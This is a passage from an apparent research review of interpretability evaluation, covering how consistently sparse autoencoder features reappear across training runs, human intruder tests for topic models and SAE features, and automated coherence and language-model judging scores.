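Song and colleagues found TopK to be the most consistent design and standard ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty to be the least. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse on GPT-2, even for SAEs with similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues also found standard SAEs to be more stable on GPT-2, though at a cost in reconstruction:

| SAE design | Active features per input | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
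|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Standard | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The second and third rows have nearly the same explained variance, but the standard SAE is still more stable, so its advantage doesn't come only from reconstructing less. However, it needs almost three times as many active features to reach that explained variance.

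Dead features, which are almost never active, probably explain much of the disagreement with Song and colleagues. Training hardly moves these features from their random starting directions. Song and colleagues found many of them in their standard SAEs on Pythia, and the MCC includes them in the average. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their SAEs with an extra loss that revives dead features. ReLU thus seems steadier on GPT-2 when its features stay in use, but nobody has shown that this holds for language models in general.

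ReLU SAEs can be unstable across runs even when they have no dead features. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained SAEs on networks that solve differential equations from physics. Each SAE had 512 features for 128 neurons, and none of the features were dead. The average similarity between runs was 0.33 to 0.37, where random directions would score about 0.25, and 1 to 2% of features had a match above 0.7.

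These networks have only two inputs, position and time, so their activations form a two-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space. An SAE can probably cover such a surface with many different sets of features. Patil and colleagues' main result is that switching off a feature affects a small part of the solution. They argue that the instability does not undermine this result because the size of the affected region was fairly steady. But they compared this size across separately trained physics networks, which does not show that two SAEs trained on the same network would find the same effects.

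The effect of dictionary size also varies. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger dictionaries and suggest that SAEs diverge as they grow. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs on the seventh layer of Pythia-160M, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% when the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features. On the fourth layer of GPT-2, the same increase reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9%. Larger language models do not always have more unstable features. At every layer and dictionary size tested on Gemma-2-2B, only 0.5 to 4% of features were unstable.

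### Reconstruction settles before the features do

Many dictionaries can reconstruct the activations about equally well, so the loss may level off long before different runs agree on the features. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, examined short training runs on stored activations. It found that reconstruction could look finished while decoders from different runs were still about as similar as random dictionaries, with scores within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training made the decoder directions more similar, but agreement on the activations and on functional tests lagged behind.

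*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu) found that features kept becoming more similar between runs long after reconstruction loss had stopped improving. On a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the loss levelled off by the 20th pass through the data. The average similarity of each feature to its nearest neighbour in another run kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and ended near 0.73, against about 0.30 for random directions. On one layer of the larger Pythia-410M, SAEs of very different sizes all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random score after enough training. Some of the apparent effect of dictionary size on similarity between runs may come from stopping training too early.

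Agreement between runs early in training can also overstate how stable the features are. When Liu restarted dead features during training, the similarity between runs jumped to 0.888 by the tenth pass, then fell below its level in ordinary training. Liu attributes the jump to the training procedure, not to anything the SAEs had learned.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, so at least in this setting, longer training alone does not remove the instability.

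### Constraints that make runs agree

Fel and colleagues make SAEs more stable by tying their features to the data. In an archetypal SAE, each direction must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Using every activation would be too expensive, so they first group the activations with k-means and average the group centres instead. A relaxed version lets each direction deviate slightly:

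D = WC + Λ, with ‖Λ‖² ≤ δ

In this formula, the rows of D are the feature directions, C holds the group centres, W holds the weights, Λ is the deviation, and δ limits its size. On several image models, ordinary SAEs had an average similarity of about 0.4 to 0.5 between runs. The relaxed archetypal SAEs were much more stable and reconstructed the activations about as well.

The constraint itself produces some of this agreement, because it limits the directions a run can learn. Fel and colleagues therefore tested whether the features were also better. On images assembled from several known objects, the relaxed SAEs separated the objects more accurately than ordinary SAEs did, and their features aligned better with the directions the models use to classify images. However, the method may not transfer easily to language. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations and could not get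 competitive reconstruction.

Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on large weights, λ(‖E‖² + ‖D‖²), to the usual loss. They hold the decoder's directions at unit length, so the penalty effectively acts only on the encoder. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live features that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%.

These percentages overstate the improvement. In the SAEs with k = 40, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features alive. About 35% of those were shared, or some 600 features, compared with up to about 330 without the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, but they did not train an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features to check.

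They also tested steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations as the model generates text, to see whether the text moves towards the feature's concept. Steering succeeded in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it. But these trials included only features for which a language model had produced a valid explanation. All 300 features sampled from the ordinary SAE had a valid explanation, compared with only 185 of the 300 sampled from the SAE trained with the penalty. If the other 115 count as failures, the success rate with the penalty drops to 8.0%.

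Another approach is to impose an order on the features. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reports better agreement than Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. Matryoshka SAEs are a fairly weak baseline, since they were among the less consistent designs in Song and colleagues' comparison. Gerasimov and colleagues gave more weight to directions in which the activations vary little, which made features more stable but reconstruction much worse.

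### Pooling features from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues combined features from several SAEs instead of changing how a single SAE trains. They went through the features in order and added each one to a pool unless its similarity to a feature already there was at least 0.7. They then estimated how often each pooled feature reappeared and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 most reproducible features. They trained this SAE briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

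The pooled SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It scored slightly better on a test of whether single features detect known concepts (0.673 against 0.656) and on automated interpretability (0.850 against 0.818), but slightly worse on two tests that switch features off. After the same training, an SAE initialized from the least reproducible features did worse than one initialized randomly.

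Pooling can therefore achieve both stability and good reconstruction, but it requires training several SAEs first. The brief final training also made some features less reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that the less stable directions help with reconstruction, which is further evidence that they aren't just noise.

The procedure resembles Icasso, but Icasso keeps the most central member of each cluster, while the pool keeps whichever member comes first. Suppose feature B has a similarity of 0.75 with both A and C, while A and C have a similarity of only 0.5. The pool keeps A and C if A comes first, but only B if B comes first. Icasso would be less sensitive to this order, but with 96 SAEs of 16,384 features each, it would have to compare about 1.2 trillion pairs.

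Unlike Icasso's quality index, the reappearance probability doesn't depend on how similar a feature is to its other neighbours, so it can't distinguish a feature with one clear counterpart from one with several nearby candidates that count as matches. The activation correlations that Lim and colleagues computed help with this and are closer to Icasso's comparison of signals.

### Runs that share their data

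SAE researchers rarely resample the data, which is Icasso's other main step. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same data in the same order. Song and colleagues also kept the dataset fixed, and say they did not test how changing the training data affects consistency. These studies therefore measure how much the features depend on the starting weights, but not on the particular text. Lim and colleagues say that a shared order probably makes the runs easier to match. Agreement may well be lower than any of these figures when runs use different samples of text.

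Ghosh and colleagues came closest to resampling when they compared SAEs trained on random subsets of activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share of strict matches rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. But the SAEs they compared differed in the amount of training data as well as the sample, so either may explain the low figures. Training two SAEs on separate, equally large sets of documents would isolate the effect of the sample, and would take no more computation than training two SAEs with different seeds on one set.

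Training SAEs from the same seed can cause a similar problem. Other researchers had matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that all these SAEs had started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on this.

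## Human tests of whether a component makes sense

A component can appear in every run and still mean nothing to a reader. For a long time, papers on topic models printed a few good topics or simply asserted that the topics were meaningful. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, instead gave people two tasks with right and wrong answers. In both, the judge has to find an intruder among items that a topic model has grouped together.

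### Word intrusion and topic intrusion

Word intrusion tests one topic at a time. Chang and colleagues took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word with low probability in that topic but high probability in another. They required the high probability because a word that was rare everywhere might have stood out for its rarity. They shuffled the six words and asked judges which one did not belong. Most people quickly find the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but can only guess in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire". A topic's model precision is the share of judges who pick the intruder, which averages one in six if they guess.

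Topic intrusion tests whether the model has assigned the right topics to a document. The judge reads the document's title and first few sentences and sees four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three are the document's strongest topics according to the model, and the intruder is a random topic from among the weak ones. The score, called topic log odds, depends on how wrong a wrong answer is. If θ holds the model's topic proportions for the document, t is the true intruder and cₛ is the topic that judge s chose, then for S judges

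TLO = (1/S) Σ (log θ_t − log θ_cₛ)

A correct answer contributes 0 to the document's score. Suppose the intruder has a proportion of 1% and a judge instead picks a topic with 20%. This mistake contributes log(0.01/0.20), or about −3.0. If two of eight judges make it and the rest are right, the document scores −0.75. If the model had given the intruder 0.1%, the score would have been −1.3 for the same two mistakes. A model that assigns more extreme proportions can therefore score worse even if judges give the same answers.

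Chang and colleagues fitted three models to 8,447 articles from the New York Times and 10,000 from Wikipedia, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. The models were LDA, the older probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), and the correlated topic model, which extends LDA by letting some topics occur together more often than others. Eight workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, did each task.

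The correlated topic model was generally the best at predicting the words of documents left out of training. It had the best average word rank in five of the six combinations of corpus and number of topics, and the best likelihood in three. Yet its topics did worst with the human judges, while LDA did best on word intrusion in most cases. Across models, better predictions tended to go with lower model precision. Choosing a model by its predictions, as was then usual, would often have meant choosing less readable topics.

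This result may be partly due to the test itself. Chang and colleagues point out that the correlated topic model's intruder words may come from topics closely related to the one being tested, which would make them harder to spot. Word intrusion thus partly measures how different a model's topics are from each other.

A low score also doesn't always mean that a topic is a jumble. One LDA topic had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Four of these words clearly belong together, but seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder. At most one worker found the real intruder, so the topic's precision was below chance. It therefore helps to record which word people chose, as well as whether they were right.

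### Overlapping topics, coverage and specialist vocabulary

A model could do well on word intrusion even if several of its topics were near-copies of the same good topic. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) added a task called topic word mixing to address this problem. The judge sees eight words and decides whether they come from one topic or two. In half of the trials, the words are one topic's top eight, and in the other half, they are the top four from each of two topics.

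To make the task hard enough, Prouteau and colleagues paired each topic with the most similar other topic in the same model. They also printed four of the eight words in bold. In mixed trials, the bold words all came from one topic, so the judge only had to decide whether the bold and plain words had different themes. In single-topic trials, they chose the bold words at random.

One study tested six kinds of topic model, each with about 10, 25 and 50 topics, on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. Ten philosophy students served as judges, five for each task, and gave nearly 4,000 answers. In the word intrusion task, judges saw four top words from a topic and one intruder, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

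The ranking of the models depended on the task. BERTopic, which clusters document embeddings, did best on word intrusion with 90% correct, and Top2Vec, another embedding-based model, did worst with 69%. On topic word mixing, Top2Vec came first with an F1 score of 0.80, and BERTopic was among the four lowest-scoring models, which had similar scores. Top2Vec's topics were easy to tell apart, but their top words often did not seem to belong together. The confidence intervals were wide, and Prouteau and colleagues caution against firm conclusions about which model is best.

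The judges agreed much less on mixing than on intrusion. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree, was 0.69 for word intrusion and 0.27 for mixing. Some disagreement is expected with such similar pairs of topics. Mixing results also depend on coherence as well as distinctness, because a single topic with an incoherent word list can look like two.

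Neither task measures coverage, which is how much of the collection the topics represent. A model could return ten clear and distinct topics about physics and miss everything the journals published on ethics. Judges who see only the topics can't tell what is missing. Prouteau and colleagues conclude that coverage is hard to test with people because text collections are so large. SAEs have the same problem, since a set of readable features may leave out much of what the network represents.

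Judges also need to know the subject. Chang and colleagues removed all proper nouns from their texts because early trials had required too much encyclopedic knowledge. This made the task fairer to the workers, but it didn't test topics that people would recognise mainly by their names. Prouteau and colleagues instead recruited students who knew the field, which is more expensive and limits the number of judges.

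### Intruder detection for SAE features

An SAE feature is active on tokens in context, often on several in a row, and has no list of top words, so a judge needs to see whole passages. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) adapted word intrusion by showing judges five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activated the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activated only other features.

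Paulo and Belrose highlighted the tokens on which the feature was active in the four activating passages. In the intruder, they highlighted random tokens, about as many on average as in the other passages. They also controlled the strength of the activations by ranking a feature's activating examples and dividing them into ten equal groups (deciles). All four activating passages in a trial came from the same decile, and the judge did not know which one.

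In most earlier tests, a person or a language model described a feature, and the description was then scored. A bad score could mean that the feature was meaningless or that the description was poor. Intruder detection removes this ambiguity by testing the feature without requiring a description, so features that people can recognise but not easily put into words can also score well.

Paulo and Belrose tested 56 features from SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. People found the intruder in 65% of trials (guessing would give 20%) and in 78% of trials from the highest deciles. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The philosophy students scored 69 to 90% on word intrusion, which has the same chance level, but single words and highlighted passages are too different for a direct comparison.

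The average is more reliable than the scores of single features. People saw only about 10 to 20 trials per feature, and a feature with a true accuracy of 65% has a standard error of 15 percentage points after ten trials. Some features that scored above 80% or below 30% probably had true accuracies closer to the average. The main result still holds, since an average of 65% is far from chance.

### How judges can succeed without understanding the feature

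The meaning of a score depends strongly on how hard the intruder is to spot. If four passages are in Arabic and the intruder is in English, even a judge who can't read Arabic will get it right. That is good evidence that the feature has something to do with Arabic, but a feature specific to Arabic poetry or news would give the same result. Distinguishing between these descriptions requires intruders that are also in Arabic.

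Small differences in how hard intruders are to spot can also bias comparisons between models. Prouteau and colleagues chose intruders that were about as frequent as the topic's own words, so that judges could not identify them by frequency. They later found that judges did slightly worse when the intruder was closer in meaning to the topic words (r = −0.145), and that the intruders were easier for some models than for others. Correcting for this did not change the models' ranking, but they recommend controlling similarity in advance.

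When passages are highlighted, the marks themselves can reveal the intruder. If a feature is usually active on several adjacent tokens, randomly scattered marks look wrong even to someone who hasn't read the text. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this in a test on protein sequences by copying the pattern of marks from one of the feature's real examples onto the intruder, so that the number, grouping and position of the marks no longer reveal it.

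That study also used some invalid intruders, in which the feature being tested was active. It drew intruders from proteins that had supplied none of the feature's examples, but the feature was still active somewhere in 329 of 5,640 intruders (5.8%). The problem was most common for features that are active very often. One had such an intruder in 22 of its 24 trials, so its low score was weak evidence about whether it was interpretable. The judge was a language model, but human judges would face the same problem. Paulo and Belrose avoided it by drawing intruders only from passages that did not activate the feature.

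Experiments with images show how much clues like these can matter. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared single neurons with NMF components in two image-recognition networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or component and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be right half the time.

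People could sometimes solve this by elimination. If the weakly activating images all show monkeys and one of the new images does too, the other must be right, whatever the component responds to. In a second experiment, Colin and colleagues therefore took the weakly activating images from the same or related categories as the strongly activating ones, and they did the same for VGG16:

| Network | Categories matched | Correct, neurons | Correct, NMF components |
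|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | no | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The NMF components did better in all three experiments, and on ResNet50 their lead grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points when the categories matched. This is good evidence that an older decomposition method can find units that are more readable than single neurons. But the researchers built each set of components from the 300 images that most activated one neuron, so the result doesn't directly apply to a dictionary learned from a whole layer's activations. They also say that matching the categories only partly solved the problem.

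In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) later measured how accurate people were with almost no useful information. They replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little about what a neuron responds to. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a different type of image model.

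An earlier study had reported scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Relative to these new baselines, ViT-B/32 ranks higher, because its score is about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50's is 23 points above. Nobody seems to have run a similar control for Paulo and Belrose's test, for example by giving judges four passages that don't activate the feature but have realistic highlighting.

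### Pointing and naming instead of choosing

In their main experiment, Colin and colleagues replaced multiple choice with a clicking task and a description task. They trained TopK SAEs on six image models and showed participants a feature's top images, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic image that strongly activated it. Some participants then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active. Clicks scored 50 at a spot with average activation and 100 at the most active spot. Other participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people.

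| Image model | Pointing score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Agreement here is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a language model's sentence embeddings. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but these features scored lowest on both pointing and agreement. A study that only asks people whether a feature makes sense to them could therefore rank models wrongly.

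Models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas did better on both tasks. For pointing, the rank correlation was 0.91, but there are only six models, and both quantities come from the same kind of heatmap. For agreement between descriptions, the correlation was 0.82, which is more convincing because the agreement score does not use heatmaps. The results apply only to features that matter for classifying images, since Colin and colleagues chose the three most important for each of 559 images.

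Naming a feature can be easier than predicting its activations. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, had people describe two features of an image model and then predict how strongly each would be active on new images. Most participants recognised the features as "branches" and "water", but their predictions had an average correlation with the true activations of only 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, with a standard deviation between people of 0.31 for water. Two features are too few to show how common this gap is, but the results show that a good label may leave much of a feature's behaviour unexplained.

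### Strong examples and weak ones

Most of these tests use only the examples that activate a component most. Chang and colleagues used a topic's top five words. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, showed 71 people pairs of image sets and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Each set held the 16 images that most activated a feature or neuron. A feature whose strongest examples all show parrots could pass such a test even if it also activated weakly on many unrelated images.

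Paulo and Belrose address this problem by measuring accuracy in each activation decile. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower for the weakest activations than for the strongest, but still well above chance. Weak activations therefore often carry some of the same meaning, and a test limited to top examples makes features look clearer than they are overall. An average over all deciles still weights them equally, although strong activations usually contribute more to the reconstruction.

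Paulo and Belrose also tested whether a feature's meaning changes with its strength. In this test all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. If the feature only marked whether something was present, the odd passage should have been impossible to identify except by guessing, which would succeed 20% of the time. A language model judge picked it out in 51% of trials when four passages came from the highest decile and one from the lowest, but in about 13% when the proportions were reversed. This difference also doesn't fit a feature that simply measures how much of something is present, because we would then expect the two cases to be about equally hard.

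### Who the judges are, and how many

Paulo and Belrose did the human judging themselves. People who study SAE features know what kinds of patterns to look for, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending, so newcomers might score lower. The two researchers could also learn a feature over repeated trials, although they mixed the features to reduce this. When two people judged the same 40 features, their scores correlated at 0.87, but each feature had only three to five trials, and the two had similar training.

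Researchers in this field often act as the judges themselves. Bricken and colleagues (2023) compared SAE features with neurons using examples from the whole range of activations, which many later studies did not do, but a single author rated all 162 features and neurons. To reduce the bias this can introduce, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) recruited 16 students with no special knowledge of interpretability. Each spent about two hours rating image features as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable.

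Many recent human studies of language-model features are small checks on an automated judge. *C²R* (2026) had three annotators test 30 features of Gemma-2-2B. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two SAE researchers independently rated interpretations of 40 features. For 92.5% of the features, they agreed on whether the interpretation was plausible. This high agreement is reassuring, but the two specialists may share habits of interpretation. A plausible interpretation can also predict a feature's activations badly.

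More judges don't help much if they all see the same flawed trial, as the topic with "taxis" shows. In a pilot study, Colin and colleagues found that testing more features stabilized a model's average score more than repeating trials on the same features did. But a user can't judge from an average whether a particular feature is trustworthy. Running just ten trials on every feature in a dictionary of 16,384 would take 163,840 judgements, or about 910 hours at 20 seconds each.

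## Automated scores in place of human judges

Human tests are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for scores a computer can calculate. Most scores for topic models measure how often a topic's top words occur together. For SAE features, researchers usually replace the human judge with a language model. In both cases, the evidence that the scores match human judgments comes from a fairly narrow set of components.

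### Counting words that occur together

Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. Let P(a) and P(b) be the probabilities that each word appears in a short stretch of text, and P(a, b) the probability that both do. Then

NPMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] / (−log P(a, b))

Suppose two words each have a probability of 0.01 and their joint probability is 0.001. If they were independent, their joint probability would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so they occur together ten times as often as chance predicts. Their NPMI is log 10 / log 1000 = 1/3. The score is 0 for independent words, 1 for words that only occur together and −1 for words that never occur together. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words, usually the top ten. The probabilities normally come from a ten-word window that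 slides over a large reference corpus such as Wikipedia.

The numerator alone, called PMI, favours rare words. Two words that always occur together have a PMI of log 100 if their probability is 1%, but log 10,000 if it is 0.01%. Their NPMI is 1 in both cases. *Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (Lau, Newman and Baldwin, 2014) found this bias in real topics. Human raters gave full marks to both "album, band, music, release, song" and "cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor". On a scale from 0 to 1, the two topics had similar NPMI scores (0.56 and 0.59) but PMI scores of 0.37 and 0.61.

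A related score, C_v, represents each top word by a list of its NPMI values with all the top words. The score is the average cosine similarity between these lists and a combined list for the whole topic. Two words can therefore count as related if they occur with the same other words, even if they rarely occur together.

To test such scores, Lau and colleagues asked people to rate the topics from Chang and colleagues' word intrusion study on a three-point scale. The topics came from nine models for each of two text collections. When the scores were averaged over each model's topics, NPMI correlated with the human ratings at 0.84 to 0.98, depending on the collection and the reference corpus. With only nine data points, a correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97.

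For single topics, NPMI correlated with the average human rating at 0.64 to 0.74. One person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's at about 0.63, so NPMI predicted the average rating at least as well as an individual rater did.

The results of the two human tests also differed for individual topics, with a correlation of about 0.65. One stray word in a topic hardly affects its rating, but judges can mistake that word for the real intruder. Conversely, judges always found the intruder among "choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist", although the topic had a very low rating. An automated score therefore can't match both tests perfectly.

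### How the link to human judgement weakened

All of these topics came from LDA, pLSI or the correlated topic model, but researchers then used NPMI to argue that newer neural topic models were better. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers that claimed more coherent topics from a neural model. None included a systematic human evaluation. About three quarters of those that used automated coherence scores did not name the reference corpus, and several calculated NPMI over whole documents, a setting that nobody had compared with human judgements.

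Hoyle and colleagues then compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on articles from Wikipedia and the New York Times. They prepared the texts identically for all three models, tried 164 random settings for each, and kept the version of each with the highest NPMI. Crowdworkers rated the resulting topics and did word intrusion tasks. Hoyle and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 15 people per topic for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. Chang and colleagues had used eight, so by this standard their study was underpowered, as was the part of Lau and colleagues' work that relied on it.

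D-VAE had clearly the best NPMI scores, with LDA second. The human evaluations had no single winner, since D-VAE did better on word intrusion but LDA had better ratings. For single topics, the rank correlation between NPMI and the human scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. This is lower than Lau and colleagues found, but the size of the drop is only approximate because they used a different correlation coefficient.

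Hoyle and colleagues tested how often an automated score would mislead someone choosing a model. They drew two random sets of 50 topics, treated them as the output of two models, and checked whether the sets differed significantly in their automated scores and in their human scores. They repeated this 1,000 times. The best result was for C_v with human ratings as the standard, where about one in five significant differences in the automated score corresponded to no meaningful difference in human judgement. For NPMI, the share was 31 to 48%.

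Automated scores disagreed with human judgements partly because esoteric topics could score highly. Respondents said they knew the words in over 90% of cases for LDA and ETM, but in 70% for D-VAE. A D-VAE topic of abbreviations from company earnings reports, including "6mo", "otc" and "qtr", had an NPMI of 0.56 but an average human rating of 1.6 out of 3. An LDA topic about city government had an NPMI of only 0.09, yet every judge found the intruder word.

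The human judges were also sometimes a poor standard. Only 23% of them found the intruder in a topic with the words "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker". That topic comes from the newspaper's property listings and would make sense to anyone who knew the collection. When Hoyle and colleagues excluded answers from people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's human scores rose, but the automated scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

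Hoyle and colleagues also suspected that neural models can score well on NPMI without describing a collection better. Many of these models use word embeddings, which encode much the same co-occurrence statistics that NPMI measures. Such a model could group words that often occur together in general, even if the group reveals little about the documents in the collection.

C_v has failed in a similar way on specialised texts. In the philosophy of science study by Prouteau and colleagues, Top2Vec had the highest C_v (0.72 to 0.80) and BERTopic the second lowest (0.52 to 0.62), but BERTopic did better than Top2Vec on human word intrusion.

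### Language models as judges of topics

A language model can do the same tasks as a human judge, so its score need not depend on word counts. *PROXANN* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first attempts, language models doing word intrusion and rating tasks sometimes agreed with people less well than the standard coherence scores did. These tasks also test only a topic's top words, not how the topic model assigns topics to documents.

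ProxAnn instead imitates how a social scientist uses a topic model, in three steps:

1. The judge reads 15 keywords and seven documents that belong strongly to a topic, and writes a label for it.
2. The judge sees seven other documents, from strongly to weakly related according to the topic model, and rates from 1 to 5 how well each fits the label.
3. The judge ranks these seven documents by how well they represent the label.

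If the topic is good, the judge's ratings and ranking should agree with the topic model's own estimates. Human and language-model judges follow nearly the same steps, except that the language model compares documents in pairs, and a statistical model combines its 21 answers into a ranking.

Hoyle and colleagues tested 48 topics from LDA, BERTopic and CTM on Wikipedia articles and summaries of US bills, and recruited at least four people per topic. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they are unrelated. The larger language models generally agreed with people at a τ of about 0.5 or more, often as well as one person agreed with the others. The small Llama-3.1-8B did poorly.

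A second test measured how often a language model came at least as close to the other annotators' answers as a randomly chosen person did. When Hoyle and colleagues compared single documents, the best models did so in 56 to 71% of cases. The significance test allowed the language model a margin of 0.1, so a model could pass without being better than a person.

Agreement was weaker on which topics were best. Topic rankings based on a language model's answers mostly had correlations well below 0.5 with rankings based on human answers. NPMI's correlations were lower still, from −0.18 to 0.01, so it was no help in ranking topics. But one person's answers also predicted the others' ranking poorly, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.41, so 24 topics per collection may be too few for a reliable ranking.

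ProxAnn replaces only one annotator, but disagreement between several annotators is often the clearest sign of a bad topic. Hoyle and colleagues also tested it only in English and against crowdworkers, who had no research question of their own. They tuned the prompts on Wikipedia topics, which may partly explain why some results were worse on the bills.

The choice of task can also change which model looks best. LDA did best and BERTopic worst with ProxAnn's human judges, whereas BERTopic had done best on word intrusion in Prouteau and colleagues' study. The two studies used different texts as well as different tasks, but a topic can have a clear list of words and still be a poor guide to which documents belong to it.

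### Topics built from SAE features

SAE features can also replace words in a topic model. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) call this a mechanistic topic model in *Model Directions, Not Words*. They run a language model on each document and count the tokens on which each SAE feature is strongly active, meaning above the 80th percentile of its usual non-zero activations. LDA or another topic model then uses these counts in place of word counts. Each topic becomes a list of features, which people interpret by reading the features' automatically written descriptions.

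NPMI can't compare such a topic with an ordinary word list, because the two share no vocabulary. Zheng and colleagues therefore showed GPT-4.1 a document and the topics two models had assigned to it, and asked which set described the document better. They made 100 comparisons for each pair of the eight models and converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

Across eight text collections and two ways of presenting topics, a mechanistic model came first in 14 of 16 cases. The advantage was largest on poems, stories and short emotional comments, where mechanistic models led their word-based counterparts by an average of 195 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 75% of comparisons. The main exception was US bills, where precise keywords described the documents better than the features' more general descriptions.

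GPT-4.1 also performed the older tests, and the results were more mixed. On poems, it found the intruder 73% of the time for the mechanistic version of LDA and 55% for ordinary LDA. On Wikipedia articles, the mechanistic version again did better on intrusion, but ordinary LDA had a slightly higher coherence rating.

Zheng and colleagues checked GPT-4.1's preferences against those of 68 people on Wikipedia articles and poems. The rank correlations between human and automated Elo scores were 0.76 to 0.95. Like Lau and colleagues' high correlations, each was calculated from only a few models, here eight. The human study still makes it less likely that GPT-4.1 simply preferred descriptions written by another language model, since people also ranked a mechanistic model first in three of four conditions.

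The results are weaker evidence about single SAE features than about topics. Zheng and colleagues used a language model to filter out unclear or irrelevant features before fitting the topics. Each topic also combines many features, so a few wrong feature descriptions might not affect it much.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

For single SAE features, most automated scores test a written explanation. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical procedure:

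1. Run the network on a large sample of text, in their case 10 million tokens, and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, 40 short passages that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short explanation.
3. Give the explanation and other passages to another language model, the scorer, and measure how well it predicts where the feature is active.

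The explanation depends on which passages are chosen in the second step. An explainer given only the strongest examples tends to write something specific that misses the weaker ones, while examples from the whole range of activations can make the explanation too vague.

In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Suppose the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 5 and 5. The scorer correctly predicts activity on the third token but wrongly predicts it on the fourth, so the correlation is 0.58. OpenAI researchers introduced this method in 2023 to explain single neurons. It takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token.

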